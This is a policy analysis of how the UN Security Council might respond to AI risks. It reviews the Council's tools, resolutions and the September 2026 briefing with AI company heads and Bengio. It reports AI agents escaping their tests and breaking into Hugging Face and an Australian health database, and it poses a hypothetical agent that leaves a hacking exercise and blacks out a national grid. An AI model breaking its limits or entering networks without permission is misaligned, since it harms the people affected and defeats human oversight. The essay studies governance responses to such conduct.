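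As of 2026, loss of control is closer to the climate precedent. The worst harm is still a forecast, powerful states have a large economic interest in the technology, and opponents can point to another UN process. The evidence is also weaker than it was for climate change, because climate scientists had decades of measurements and AI researchers have one summer of serious incidents. The case is easier in one respect, since only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, while almost everyone burns fuel. A general resolution on loss of control would still probably fail much as the climate draft did, and the United States, which opposed new global AI governance in September 2026, might cast the veto this time.

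### How the notes handle the dispute

Britain mostly avoided the question of whether AI is a matter for the Council. In the note that Woodward circulated, it recalled the Council's primary responsibility but gave it a role only "in considering how new technologies intersect with its mandate", which members could hardly object to. Britain cited no Charter article and didn't call AI a threat to the peace. In its last guiding question, however, it assumed that preventing AI from worsening conflicts is the Council's job.

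Korea tried to preempt the complaint about duplication by pointing to risks that other UN processes might not cover. Its debate also had a modest aim, which the United Nations described as supporting the Council's efforts to "foster a shared understanding" of AI's opportunities and challenges. But Korea's question about using the Council's "tools and mandates" against misuse invited argument over whether the Council should use them at all.

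We know France had a concept note for September 2026 because Repkin criticised it. According to RAPSI, he said it was counterproductive to look at AI only in terms of risk, when the technology also offered reliability, safety and speed. Three years earlier, Polyanskiy had complained that Britain's long list of uses and dangers had no clear connection to peace and security. A presidency can hardly satisfy both of them. Including the benefits of AI makes a note more welcome to countries that want access to the technology, but blurs the reason for bringing it to the Council. A note that covers only the dangers gives a clear reason but sounds one-sided.

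The French approach was probably more effective in this exchange. In RAPSI's account, Repkin did not repeat the claim that the link between AI and security was artificial. He said that Russia had no objection in principle to studying what AI means for international peace and security, as long as governments did so by consensus and preferably outside the Security Council.

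## What the Council could do about each threat

Britain's 2023 concept note, which Woodward circulated, invited Security Council members to "champion", "affirm" and "consider". Members can champion or affirm something in speeches and statements without having to change what they do. Britain's one firmer idea was to take account of AI in mandates and resolutions.

Korea went a little further in 2025. According to Security Council Report's summary of its guiding questions, Korea asked how the Council might "assist" in ensuring that states apply AI responsibly, "address" the risks of misuse, and "strengthen and improve" existing initiatives at the UN and elsewhere. Addressing a risk through the Council's "tools and mandates" could mean anything up to sanctions, but Korea left the choice of tool to the speakers. The question about existing initiatives is mostly about work outside the Council,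 since most of them are in other forums.

The best guide to France's position is what Barrot said from the chair in September 2026. 尚 and 谭 report that he urged countries to write rules together within the UN, strengthen safeguards and oversight, and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. In October, he described the meeting as the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI that would take time but was irreversible. France asked for much more than Britain had, though some of the difference from Britain's "consider" comes from the kind of text, since ministers speak more freely than the diplomats who draft notes. None of France's proposals was a job for the Council in particular, and most would have to be carried out elsewhere.

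### From a meeting record to binding measures

The Council's possible outcomes differ in who has to agree to them and who then has to act.

| Outcome | Agreement needed | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting record | None on the substance; nine votes if a member contests the agenda | Nobody |
| Presidential statement | All fifteen members | No state, though it commits the Council politically |
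| Request for regular reports | All fifteen in a statement, or nine votes and no veto in a resolution | The Secretary-General and UN staff |
| Change to a peacekeeping or sanctions mandate | Nine votes and no veto | The mission or expert panel; all states, where the change concerns sanctions |
| Thematic resolution | Nine votes and no veto | Depends on the wording |
| Binding measures under Chapter VII | Nine votes and no veto, including for the finding of a threat | All UN member states |

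A meeting record preserves what each government said, so others can hold it to its words later. Members who want slightly more can issue their own statement, which needs nobody else's consent. Slovenia and three other members did this on 31 December 2025, promising to "remain seized of the implications of AI", the Council's usual phrase for keeping a subject under review. The Stimson Center sees the statement as a way for interested members to follow the subject without fighting over who should govern AI. But such a promise carries little weight, since Slovenia's term on the Council ended the day it made this one.

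A presidential statement needs the agreement of every Council member, so its drafters can include only what the most reluctant member will accept. The Swiss statement of October 2024 contained only a general promise about science, and according to Security Council Report, attempts to turn that promise into regular analysis from the Secretary-General failed.

That failure mattered because a regular report puts a subject on the Council's calendar whether or not that month's president cares about it. AI has no agenda item or reporting cycle, so each formal debate has depended on some government choosing to hold one. By contrast, the Secretary-General reports twice a year on the Islamic State group (ISIL or Da'esh). When Alexandre Zouev, then acting head of the UN's counter-terrorism office, presented the report in February 2026, speakers warned of the group's increased use of advanced AI (United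 Nations, 2026). The UN official who presented the next report in August, the twenty-third in the series, told members that terrorist groups were exploiting advances in AI (United Nations, 2026). Terrorists' use of AI therefore comes before the Council every six months without anyone having to write a concept note about it.

The Council has easier alternatives to a formal reporting cycle. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) recommends recurring briefings on AI and more use of the experts the Council already has. It argues that a new subsidiary body or agenda item would need a consensus that the permanent members don't have. Security Council Report proposes an informal expert group on technology, which interested members could run themselves. It also suggests that UN staff keep a running list of the wording members have already accepted, which would help because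 diplomats find it much easier to repeat an agreed phrase than to negotiate a new one.

Changing a mandate is the most practical way for the Council to give its concerns about AI some legal weight. It has to renew most peacekeeping and sanctions mandates regularly, so members can add a sentence about AI to a text they need to adopt anyway. The Council might tell a mission to track fabricated videos that endanger its staff, or ask a panel of sanctions experts to report on how the targets of sanctions use AI. But a permanent member can end a panel's work by vetoing its renewal, as Russia did in March 2024 with the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. That panel had investigated North Korean hackers' thefts of cryptocurrency, which is close to the work a panel on malicious use of AI would do.

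A thematic resolution deals with a subject in general rather than one country or conflict. Whether it is binding depends largely on its verbs. Under Article 25 of the Charter, UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so a paragraph in which the Council "decides" that states shall do something creates a duty, while one in which it "calls upon" them usually creates an expectation. A resolution on AI could win more votes by using "calls upon" throughout, but every government would then be free to ignore it.

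Chapter VII removes most of that freedom. Under Article 41, the Council can order measures short of force, including interrupting "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". Security Council Report notes that some lawyers read the last phrase as covering digital networks. On that reading, the Council could order every state to cut a named group off from cloud computing. The power would be much harder to use against copies of a model on servers nobody can trace, because the order would have to specify where they are. Article 42 allows military action "by air, sea, or land forces". This could arguably also extend to cyber operations, but the text gives that reading less support.

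### Reaching companies through governments

Barrot wrote that he had decided to "convoquer", or summon, the heads of the companies involved, but the Council can only invite people to brief it. Sam Altman could have declined, and the Council could not have enforced any promise he made there. According to Barrot, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised, before the accidents of summer 2026, to secure their models better.

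The Charter is a treaty among states, so the Article 25 duty to carry out Council decisions falls on governments rather than companies. If the Council wants developers to report escaped agents, it has to require states to make them do so. Each government must then pass or amend a law, assign an agency to apply it, and punish companies that don't comply. Companies answer to their national regulator, not to the Council.

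Even the Council's sanctions lists depend on national law. They name businesses as well as people, including North Korean trading firms and money exchanges that served the Islamic State. But a bank freezes an account because its own country's law requires it, and in a country that hasn't passed such a law, the money may keep moving.

A binding Council decision would apply to every UN member at once, whereas a developer can avoid one country's strict rules by moving its riskiest tests abroad. However, either the United States or China could veto such a decision to protect its developers.

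### Where malicious use already has machinery

The Council adopted resolution 1373 unanimously on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on the United States. It acted under Chapter VII and addressed every state, not just those that had sheltered al-Qaida. The resolution requires states to make it a crime to fund terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven, stop supplying them with weapons and bring them to justice. States must also take steps to prevent attacks, including early warning to other states.

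These duties apply whatever tools an attacker uses. If a group uses a language model to plan a bombing, the state where it operates has to try to stop it. In 2001 the Council also called on states to exchange information faster on the "use of communications technologies by terrorist groups". Governments could already apply that call to AI without a new vote.

The resolution also created the Counter-Terrorism Committee, which includes all fifteen Council members. The committee's expert directorate visits countries with their consent and reports on gaps in their laws. In Delhi in October 2022, the committee adopted a declaration on terrorists' use of new technologies, followed a year later by non-binding principles on drones. It could write similar principles on AI, but it works by consensus, so one member could delay them.

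Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in April 2004, covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It forbids states to help any non-state actor obtain them, and requires states to pass and enforce laws against anyone who tries. A non-state actor is a person or entity acting without a state's lawful authority, so the term covers a lone chemist as well as a terrorist group and, in principle, a company. States must also track and guard the materials used in these weapons, and control their export. A committee of Council members monitors how states carry out the resolution, and the Council has extended its mandate to 2032.

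Someone who uses an AI model to design a nerve agent is therefore doing something that every state already has a duty to outlaw. It is less clear whether the model itself falls under the resolution's controls. These apply to "related materials", which include technology, but only if a treaty or similar arrangement covers it or a state has put it on a national control list. A specialised program for designing toxins could plausibly go on such a list. A general-purpose chatbot that also helps students with chemistry is a much harder case, because any control strict enough to stop a poisoner would also hinder many students.

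Finally, the Council could use its sanctions committees. Anyone on its list for the Islamic State and al-Qaida faces an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo, and committee members add names by consensus. Someone who knowingly builds AI tools for either group could be listed for supporting it, and the committee wouldn't need to mention AI.

The Council's existing tools fit malicious use best when the attacker is a known terrorist group or the goal is a weapon of mass destruction. Resolution 1373 doesn't define terrorism, so governments can disagree about who is covered. It usually doesn't cover a criminal gang that wants only money. In practice, it usually doesn't cover a hostile government's own cyber unit either, although the Council can deal with that as a dispute between states. Resolution 1540 doesn't help with a cyberattack, even one that kills many people, because a computer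 program is not a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

### The terrorism statement of September 2026

On 11 September 2026, the Council issued the presidential statement on terrorism that members had been negotiating under France's presidency. The statement expressed deep concern over terrorists' growing use of new technologies, and particular concern over their use of the internet, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026). It also raised their misuse of drones against critical infrastructure and public places. Members acknowledged that new technology could also help counter-terrorism, and stressed that states should cooperate against terrorists' use of it.

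Xinhua's account does not mention AI, but Prokerala's wire story, *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones*, quotes a sentence that names artificial intelligence alongside drones, satellites and social media. The story attributes the sentence to a "press statement", however, which is a less formal kind of text that also needs the agreement of all fifteen members. In the sentence, the Council tells itself to "establish an effective system" against such uses. That would be odd wording for a negotiated document, so the sentence may come from a summary of the meeting. Both reports say members were worried about terrorists' use of new technology, but neither establishes whether the adopted text names AI.

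Either way, the words "new technologies" are broad enough to include AI, and a sanctions expert or counter-terrorism official can cite them, though they create no new duty. The Council had already adopted statements on terrorism in December 2022, as PTI's *Under India's presidency, UNSC adopts statement underscoring obligation of nations* reported at the time, and in 2025, according to the United Nations (2025). The UN News preview called this one the first in five years, but it may have been counting only statements of a certain kind.

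The episode shows that the Council can agree quickly on a technology when it belongs to an enemy all fifteen members share. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador, pointed out that every country on the Council had suffered terrorist attacks, Prokerala reported. When the same fifteen governments discussed escaped AI agents twelve days later, they had no common enemy.

### What loss of control would need

None of these tools fits an AI system that breaks its limits on its own. Resolution 1373 covers terrorists and the people who help them. Resolution 1540 covers non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and a sanctions committee needs a person, company or group to list. A travel ban would not work on an AI agent, and its developer probably intended it to stay within its limits.

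The General Assembly's work on cybersecurity comes closer, but it also focuses on culprits. States have agreed on eleven voluntary norms for their conduct online. Under one, they should respond when another state seeks help because its critical infrastructure is "subject to malicious ICT acts", in Security Council Report's paraphrase (ICT is information and communications technology). Under another, they should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. If a country's leading AI company lost track of an agent, the government could reply that nobody acted maliciously and that it knew nothing, in which case it would not be in breach of either norm, read literally.

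Speakers at the September 2026 meeting proposed versions of four things that are missing: incident reporting, notification between states, common tests and verification.

Incident reporting would start with the developer, which would have to tell its own government when a system broke its limits. The hard part is deciding which incidents to include. A duty to report every agent that deletes the wrong file would give officials more reports than they could handle, while a duty limited to deaths would not have covered the Hugging Face incident. A sensible trigger might be that an AI system entered a computer network without the owner's permission. The rule would also need a deadline, because a warning that arrives after three months, as Australia's did, is too late to be of much use.

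The next step is for one government to notify another. States already have a partial channel for this in a directory of contacts for cyber incidents, and 121 of them had named someone by January 2026, according to Security Council Report. But they have not agreed to use it when the source is a company's runaway agent. The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents offers a model. Governments adopted it within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, which the Soviet Union had been slow to tell its neighbours about. A state that joins must warn others of a nuclear accident if the radiation could cross borders and affect their safety. It doesn't have to admit fault, which makes it easier to give the warning.

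Countries need common tests because a warning means little if each country measures danger differently. Governments would have to agree on how to check whether an AI agent tries to leave a test environment or hides what it has done, and on what result should worry them. Technical institutes would do this much better than diplomats, and the Council could play a small part by asking to hear the results.

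Verification means checking that governments and companies are doing what they promised, which could require inspectors to see a developer's logs or visit its data centres. Companies would worry about exposing trade secrets, and armies would worry about exposing military programmes. The Council has ordered intrusive inspections before, most famously of Iraq's weapons in 1991, just after Iraq had lost the Gulf War. No permanent member would accept the same terms for its AI companies, so verification, if it happens at all, will probably depend on consent.

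The Council could encourage all four, but it is poorly suited to designing them because their details need years of technical work and the consent of states that have no seat on the Council. It would contribute most by adopting a short text in which it asks governments to warn each other, and leaving the forms and deadlines to others.

### One blackout with two possible causes

In a hypothetical case, a country of eight million people loses electricity for two days in February after someone or something enters the grid operator's network and shuts down several substations. Forty people die, mostly in hospitals and unheated flats.

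In the first version, an Islamic State affiliate already on the Council's sanctions list sent the commands to the grid. Its members downloaded an AI model, used it to find a flaw in the grid operator's software, and posted a video the next morning. In the second version, a company based in a permanent member state was testing an AI agent on a hacking exercise. The agent got onto the internet, mistook the grid for part of the exercise, and sent the same commands.

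The Council can meet within a day in both versions. For the attack, members have a standing agenda item on terrorism and many earlier speeches to draw on. For the accident, the victim's ambassador first has to know whom to complain about, and nobody posts a video claiming responsibility. If the company notices the accident only on the third day and its government passes the news on a week later, many speakers at the first meeting will accuse the wrong country.

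The Council condemns terrorist attacks so often that its statements follow a nearly standard text, and all fifteen members would agree on one within a day or two if terrorists used AI. After the loss-of-control accident, they would argue over what to call it. The victim state would want "attack" and the company's home state would want "incident". If both sat on the Council, both would have to accept the text, so it might offer little more than condolences. A victim state without a seat couldn't hold out for "attack".

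The Secretary-General's next six-monthly report on the Islamic State would cover the attack without any new request. The Council could ask for a special report on the accident, which no existing report would cover, but its writers would depend on the company for its record of what the agent did, and on the company's government to make it hand that record over.

After the attack, the sanctions committee could add the organisers to its list, along with anyone who knowingly rented them computers. After the accident, it would have nobody to add, and sanctioning the company would require a new sanctions regime, created by a resolution that the company's home state could veto. If the country hosted a peacekeeping mission, the Council could assign the mission to protect substations or supply generators after either event.

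**The thematic resolution.** In 2017 the Council adopted resolution 2341, on protecting critical infrastructure from terrorists, and it could adopt another that mentions AI. After the accident, it could call on states to make developers report escapes and to warn each other. "Call on" is soft wording, so the home state might well let the text pass, particularly if its voters had seen the hospitals on television, but it would resist any sentence implying that it owed compensation.

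**Chapter VII.** The Council treats any act of international terrorism as a threat to the peace, so it could act quickly after the attack, and resolution 1373 would already oblige every state to deny the attackers shelter. If a government refused to surrender them, the Council could impose sanctions on it, as it did on Libya in 1992 over the bombing of a passenger jet above Lockerbie. In the second version, the Council could declare the runaway agent a threat, much as it did with Ebola, and order the home state to shut the agent down and preserve the evidence. The home state would probably shut it down anyway, if only to limit embarrassment, and would then veto the resolution on the grounds that the problem was solved.

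The victim might do better by asking for an investigation under Article 34, although that sounds like a weaker request. Article 34 is in Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, where the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, as it does not in Chapter VII. Permanent members have mostly ignored this requirement for decades, and the home state could deny that there was a dispute. But it would have to argue in public that there was no dispute over a power cut that killed forty people.

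The Council's options would also depend heavily on where the company was based, even if the agent, the blackout and the deaths were the same. If its home were a small country with no veto or powerful allies, the Council could take nearly every measure it could take after a terrorist attack, except condemning an attacker.

A notification rule would have helped the victim more than any of these votes. If the company had reported the escape within the hour, and its government had then phoned the grid operator's government, engineers could have cut the outside connection before the second substation went down.

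## How states answered the French framing in September 2026

On Monday 14 September 2026, nine days before the Council met on AI, a French diplomatic source said that a meeting would probably take place the following week, during the General Assembly. The headline of Boursorama's *IA* (2026) called it a "potential" meeting. Concept notes often arrive late. Britain dated its 2023 letter four days before its meeting and Korea dated its 2025 letter five days before, but outsiders had known about the Korean meeting for weeks. In 2026 delegations had less time to get a new position from their capitals, and at least one speech, the American one, closely followed what the United States had told the General Assembly the day before.

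### How France chose its subject and its briefers

The summer's break-ins gave France its reason to hurry. Barrot wrote that his government considered the risk serious enough for the Council to take up, but that doesn't explain why the Council was the right body. France's argument about dual-use expertise, which the Center on International Cooperation summarises, does explain this, but only for malicious use. It doesn't cover an agent that breaks into a company to find the answers to a test, because that agent isn't spreading dual-use expertise such as knowledge of chemistry. France therefore put both topics on one agenda with a strong case from recent events for discussing loss of control, but a strong jurisdictional case only for discussing malicious use.

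Descriptions of the meeting indicate what France asked members to address. According to Kilani, Bonnafont later told the Council that the meeting had dealt with the risks of malicious use of the most advanced models and of a possible loss of control over them. 尚 and 谭 describe its purpose more broadly, as exploring how to respond to the risks that fast-moving AI poses to international peace and security. Neither account includes the guiding questions. All four briefers brought proposals for cooperation between states, so France may well have asked for some.

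Barrot said he called in Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue because governments know only about the incidents someone has told them of. On that account, the meeting was partly a hearing. Altman and Amodei ran the companies whose models had got out of their tests, and Delangue ran Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into. Barrot calls Hugging Face "Franco-American", while Xinhua calls it a US company. He evidently saw one of the victims as partly French.

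Yoshua Bengio was the only briefer who didn't run one of these companies, and as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, he could speak with some of the UN's own authority. No briefer represented a government that had suffered a breach. Australia would have been an obvious choice, but its prime minister disclosed the breach of its health database only on the day of the meeting, probably too late to change the speakers.

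### What the four briefers proposed

Bengio proposed the strictest remedy. Xinhua reports that he asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared mechanism for reporting them, and international agreements to promote technical solutions that make AI safe by design. According to Stanciuc, he also called for licensing the most advanced AI. Licensing normally requires a company to get permission in advance, as an airline must before it carries passengers. An AI company could therefore be barred from training or releasing a model until it had shown a regulator that the model was safe. Bengio didn't think the companies had to wait for a law to slow down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said.

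Altman began with the principles that people should remain at the centre of decisions about AI, that scientific progress and growth should be "by people and for people", and that AI should help individuals realise their potential. Few would dispute these principles, but they are hard to enforce. In practical terms, he wanted common standards for measuring what advanced models can do and assessing their risks, and fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure could share new vulnerabilities. For example, if an AI model finds a flaw in the software that runs water treatment plants, their operators need to know before criminals do, and a public announcement would alert both at once.

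Amodei began with a benefit, describing a molecular machine that Anthropic had announced and that might turn out to be a new gene-editing mechanism with uses in gene therapy. He probably didn't intend this to illustrate dual-use technology, but biologists worry about misuse of the kind of model that can help find new gene-editing tools. He then said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole".

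He then proposed three kinds of cooperation. The first was a set of narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was ways to evaluate what advanced models can do and verify that states are keeping their commitments. The third was common global tests for misuse and loss of control, along with a system for notifying other countries of AI incidents "significant to global security".

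The biological weapons agreement is the easiest of these to win support for and would change the least. The Biological Weapons Convention already covers weapons made with AI, but it has no inspectors, so governments have long had to rely largely on trust that others comply. Amodei's verification proposal could add something new, though it would be much harder to negotiate.

Delangue said companies shouldn't keep increasingly capable systems entirely behind closed doors, and suggested that they should have to share full agent traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did, including the commands it ran and the results it got. With the full trace of a break-in, other companies could look for the same pattern in their own systems. But a detailed record of a successful attack is also a set of instructions, so somebody would have to decide who can read it and how soon.

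He also said that science-fiction imagery and language that treats AI as human can increase public fear and shouldn't drive decisions. The chairman of the same meeting used such imagery, comparing AI to HAL 9000.

| Proposal | Briefer | What governments would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Common definition of incidents and shared reporting | Bengio | Agree on what counts, then make developers report it |
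| Fast reporting and classification, with secure channels for vulnerabilities | Altman | Set up the channels and decide who may use them |
| Notification of incidents significant to global security | Amodei | Warn other states about the gravest cases |
| Mandatory sharing of full agent traces | Delangue | Require companies to hand over detailed records |
| Common standards or tests for advanced models | Altman, Amodei | Agree on how to measure danger |
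| Evaluation and verification | Amodei | Let others check models and promises |
| Ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei | Accept the ban and apply it at home |
| International agreements on AI that is safe by design | Bengio | Promote technical research and its use |
| Licensing of the most advanced AI | Bengio | Refuse permission to companies that can't show safety |

All four wanted better reporting of incidents, but they wouldn't all have reported the same ones. Delangue would have required OpenAI to share the whole trace of the Hugging Face break-in. Bengio's shared definition would presumably have covered the case, since he described it to the Council as a cyberattack. Amodei's threshold might not have. An intrusion at one software company embarrassed the industry but hardly threatened global security, so a government could have followed his rule without reporting it.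 His higher threshold would spare diplomats many minor reports, but they would also miss the minor cases from which engineers learn most.

Licensing would give a government the most power over a developer, because the government could stop a model before it harmed anyone. Altman told the Council that companies shouldn't build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, which is close to the condition a licence would impose. In Xinhua's account, he did not say who should judge the evidence. If the company judges its own evidence, the condition is a promise like those OpenAI had made about security before the summer.

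The briefers also agreed that concentration of power is a danger, though France hadn't put it on the agenda. Bengio named it as one of his three threats. Borenstein and Peltz report that Altman and Amodei both asked the world to make sure that no single company or country ends up holding the power of AI. Delangue called the "asymmetry of powerful AI" the biggest risk, meaning that attackers could outmatch defenders and that a handful of companies and countries could leave everyone else behind. He recommended more open-source AI to spread the technology. This could help the companies and countries that are behind, but it might not help defenders, because attackers can download open models too.

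### The permanent members

**France** accepted both threats and wanted the Council to deal with them. Barrot, who chaired the meeting, also compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said the international community must now regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. The precedent is less encouraging than he suggested, because regulation was slow to arrive. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on atomic energy that reported to the Security Council. The commission deadlocked within a few years because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections and control. The International Atomic Energy Agency wasn't created until 1957, and a similar delay would put AI rules in the late 2030s.

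French President Macron told the General Assembly on 22 September that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He acknowledged that a race to build the most advanced models was already under way and said France intended to take part. He also wanted public capacity to audit the models, to avoid depending on "a handful of private actors". A country can reasonably build AI while asking for rules, but doing both gives other governments a reason to ask whether France wants to slow the race or catch up.

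**The United Kingdom** was the most receptive to the companies' warnings. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said the executives were telling governments "in stark terms" that governments couldn't leave it to the companies to prevent disaster. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said. According to 尚 and 谭, he said governments must ensure AI is safe and its developers transparent, and must get better at guarding against AI accidents. In his view, countries will get the full benefits of AI only once regulation is in place.

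These remarks clearly cover loss of control, at least in the form of accidents. They are less clear about malicious use, although Britain had included that risk in its own note three years earlier and had no reason to doubt it since. Miliband spoke at the Council but pointed to the G20 instead, saying that Britain would put control of AI at the heart of the group's discussions when it takes over the presidency in 2027, and would seek a single set of global standards. All five permanent members of the Council belong to the G20, so a deal there would include the countries whose companies matter most. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could still block one.

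**The United States** objected more to the proposed remedy than to the description of the problem. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control of AI were no reason to pause its development or to create a new global structure to constrain it. Instead, he told "our allies and partners" that Washington wanted them to share in the benefits. The Center on International Cooperation reports that he accepted dialogue in principle but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In the US mission's text, which the Center links to, this warning applies to talks "in this forum and in others", so it covers the Security Council.

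President Trump had been blunter the day before, telling the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would encourage the technology instead of reining it in. He also said that his government would watch AI closely and lead in it safely and responsibly. Neither man has publicly denied that models can escape or that criminals can misuse them. A government can believe in a danger and still think that an international body would handle it badly. The US government also wants to win a race with China, and it would be the one giving something up.

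**China** sounded more accommodating but committed to less than its tone suggested. According to 尚 and 谭, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and cooperation and for giving equal weight to development and security. They don't report him taking a position on either of the two threats France raised. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes China's position as a call for shared global governance, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

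Beijing risks little by saying it is "not opposed" while Washington is certain to object. A better test of China's position would be whether it let foreign experts examine a Chinese company's most advanced model, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone asked it to. A "UN framework" also need not mean the Security Council, and China is setting up its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation.

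**Russia** acknowledged more of the dangers of AI than it had in 2023, including AI-enabled cyberattacks, but still wanted each state to set its own controls and other UN forums to handle the international work. Like the United States, it refuses to let an international body write rules for its developers. The United States is protecting its leading AI companies, while Russia objects to the West's lead in the field.

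### Pakistan and the governments outside the chamber

Xinhua's two reports on the meeting and Borenstein and Peltz's report mention no speeches by the ten elected members. Pakistan is one of the ten, and its own press did cover its speech. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) summarises the speech by Ishaq Dar, the foreign minister and deputy prime minister.

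Dar accepted malicious use as a threat. He said AI was intensifying misinformation and cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure by "state and non-state actors". This is more direct than the British and Korean notes, which named neither group. He also took loss of control seriously, in a broad sense. He wanted human judgment at every stage of AI's design and development, and said that people must be able to limit which capabilities AI gains and how fast it gains them. That goes further than stopping an escaped agent, because it would mean deciding in advance that some agents should not exist. In the same speech he asked for restraint in military AI, where he worried about miscalculation and leaders having too little time to decide.

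He then objected that a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion if a few countries set the pace of advanced AI and hold others back through restrictions. None of the permanent members was likely to raise this objection. He said decisions about the risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan backed calls to pace the development of the most advanced models, provided that pacing did not become "a new form of gatekeeping".

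This is a good objection to several of the proposals before the Council. A licence might require lawyers, safety teams and months of testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic could afford but a start-up in Lahore probably could not. Common tests raise the same problem if American and British institutes design them around American and British models. Dar's description also fits the G20 plan well, since Pakistan isn't a member. The objection is weaker against incident reporting, because a country with few AI companies has little to report and much to gain from being warned.

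Dar preferred forums that were under UN auspices and open to every state, and he welcomed the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva earlier in the year. He also said that Pakistan was a founding member of China's new organisation. So Pakistan used its Council seat to argue that the most important decisions should be made elsewhere. Its only proposal suited to the Council was for confidence-building measures, which are practical steps to make rivals less likely to misread each other. Dar wanted these to cover general-purpose models as well as military systems. Such measures have practical importance for Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and recently fought a war with its neighbour.

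Two other elected members, Denmark and Greece, had supported Slovenia's joint statement on AI nine months earlier, according to the Stimson Center.

Because France had chosen a briefing over an open debate, states without a Council seat had to speak elsewhere. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 statements in that week's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, compared with five statements four years earlier. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked for a UN convention on AI and said that a common legal framework was "long overdue". Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, who had chaired the Council's debate on AI the year before, proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country misses out on AI's basic benefits. Guterres proposed a risk management framework with independent oversight. Both presidents' proposals would have been relevant to the French meeting, although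 neither falls clearly under malicious use or loss of control.

| State | Malicious use as a threat | Loss of control as a threat | Role for the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Accepted | Accepted | Yes, as a start towards global rules |
| United Kingdom | Accepted in its 2023 note; less explicit in 2026 | Accepted, in the form of accidents | A place to raise the issue; standards through the G20 |
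| United States | Not disputed | A worry, but no reason to pause | Dialogue only |
| China | General reference to security | General reference to security | Unclear; open to oversight within the UN |
| Russia | Accepted for cyberattacks | Accepted in part; each state sets its own controls | Preferably none; other UN forums |
| Pakistan | Accepted, by states and others | Accepted, including limits on future capabilities | Limited; decisions in forums open to all |

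### Rules, rule-makers and company briefers

None of these six governments is on record telling the Council that advanced AI is harmless. They disagreed mainly about how to respond to the danger. France, Britain and Pakistan concluded that countries need common rules, while the United States concluded that they don't. There is a serious argument for the American position, which is that international rules restrain only those who obey them. If American companies slowed down and a Chinese company quietly carried on, the world would have the same dangerous models a little later, from a developer that was less open about them. Bengio answers that no country can contain the risk alone, which is also true. Together, the two points make a case for verification, the proposal that states find hardest to accept.

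The choice between rules and no rules is also less stark than the speeches suggest. Borenstein and Peltz report that, on the eve of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Center on International Cooperation's review of the week, published on 8 October, refers to "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". Such an arrangement closely resembles what Amodei asked the Council for. Washington was thus willing to share warnings with its main rival in the same week that it refused any new global structure, which suggests that it objected to the institution, and perhaps to the audience.

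A two-country arrangement is quick to negotiate and includes the two countries that lead in AI development, but it doesn't help countries outside it, such as Australia. The governments that most need a warning may be those that have no AI companies and therefore little to offer in exchange.

Hardly any two governments agreed on who should write the rules. Britain wanted standards through the G20, France wanted them through the UN, and Russia wanted consensus between governments in specialised forums. Pakistan wanted every state to take part, and China favoured the UN while building a new organisation. Countries tend to favour the forum where they have the most influence. Their arguments can still be sincere, but the choice of forum partly determines the rules, and governments know this when they argue about procedure.

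States also disagreed, more quietly, about the companies' place in the chamber. Russia demanded dialogue between governments, which would leave the executives out. Miliband treated the executives' testimony as the best evidence for regulation, since they were in effect speaking against their own freedom of action. Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Pakistan's minister objected to companies making the decisions, which is different from objecting to their giving evidence.

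The companies know things that no government does, and France could hardly have examined the summer's incidents without them. But Xinhua's summaries of Altman's and Amodei's speeches contain principles, benefits and proposals, but no account of how their companies' agents got out. If the aim was to learn about incidents that governments hadn't heard of, a public briefing was an odd choice, because speakers read prepared statements to cameras and ambassadors rarely cross-examine them. Members might have learned more from a closed meeting with an engineer from each company and an hour for questions, though fewer foreign ministers would have attended.

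A company chief who briefs the Council chooses which remedies to recommend. Neither executive whose agents had escaped is reported to have proposed a licence. The scientist did propose one, and its absence from the companies' lists is a good reason to keep inviting people who don't sell AI.

### From the September meeting to December 2026

The accounts of the meeting mention no resolution or statement agreed by its members. Kratsios and Russia's deputy ambassador both opposed new international controls, so any text that all fifteen governments could have signed would have had very little substance.

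Daniel Forti, who follows the UN for the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told the Associated Press that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" of global discussions on AI but had not yet been shut out of them.

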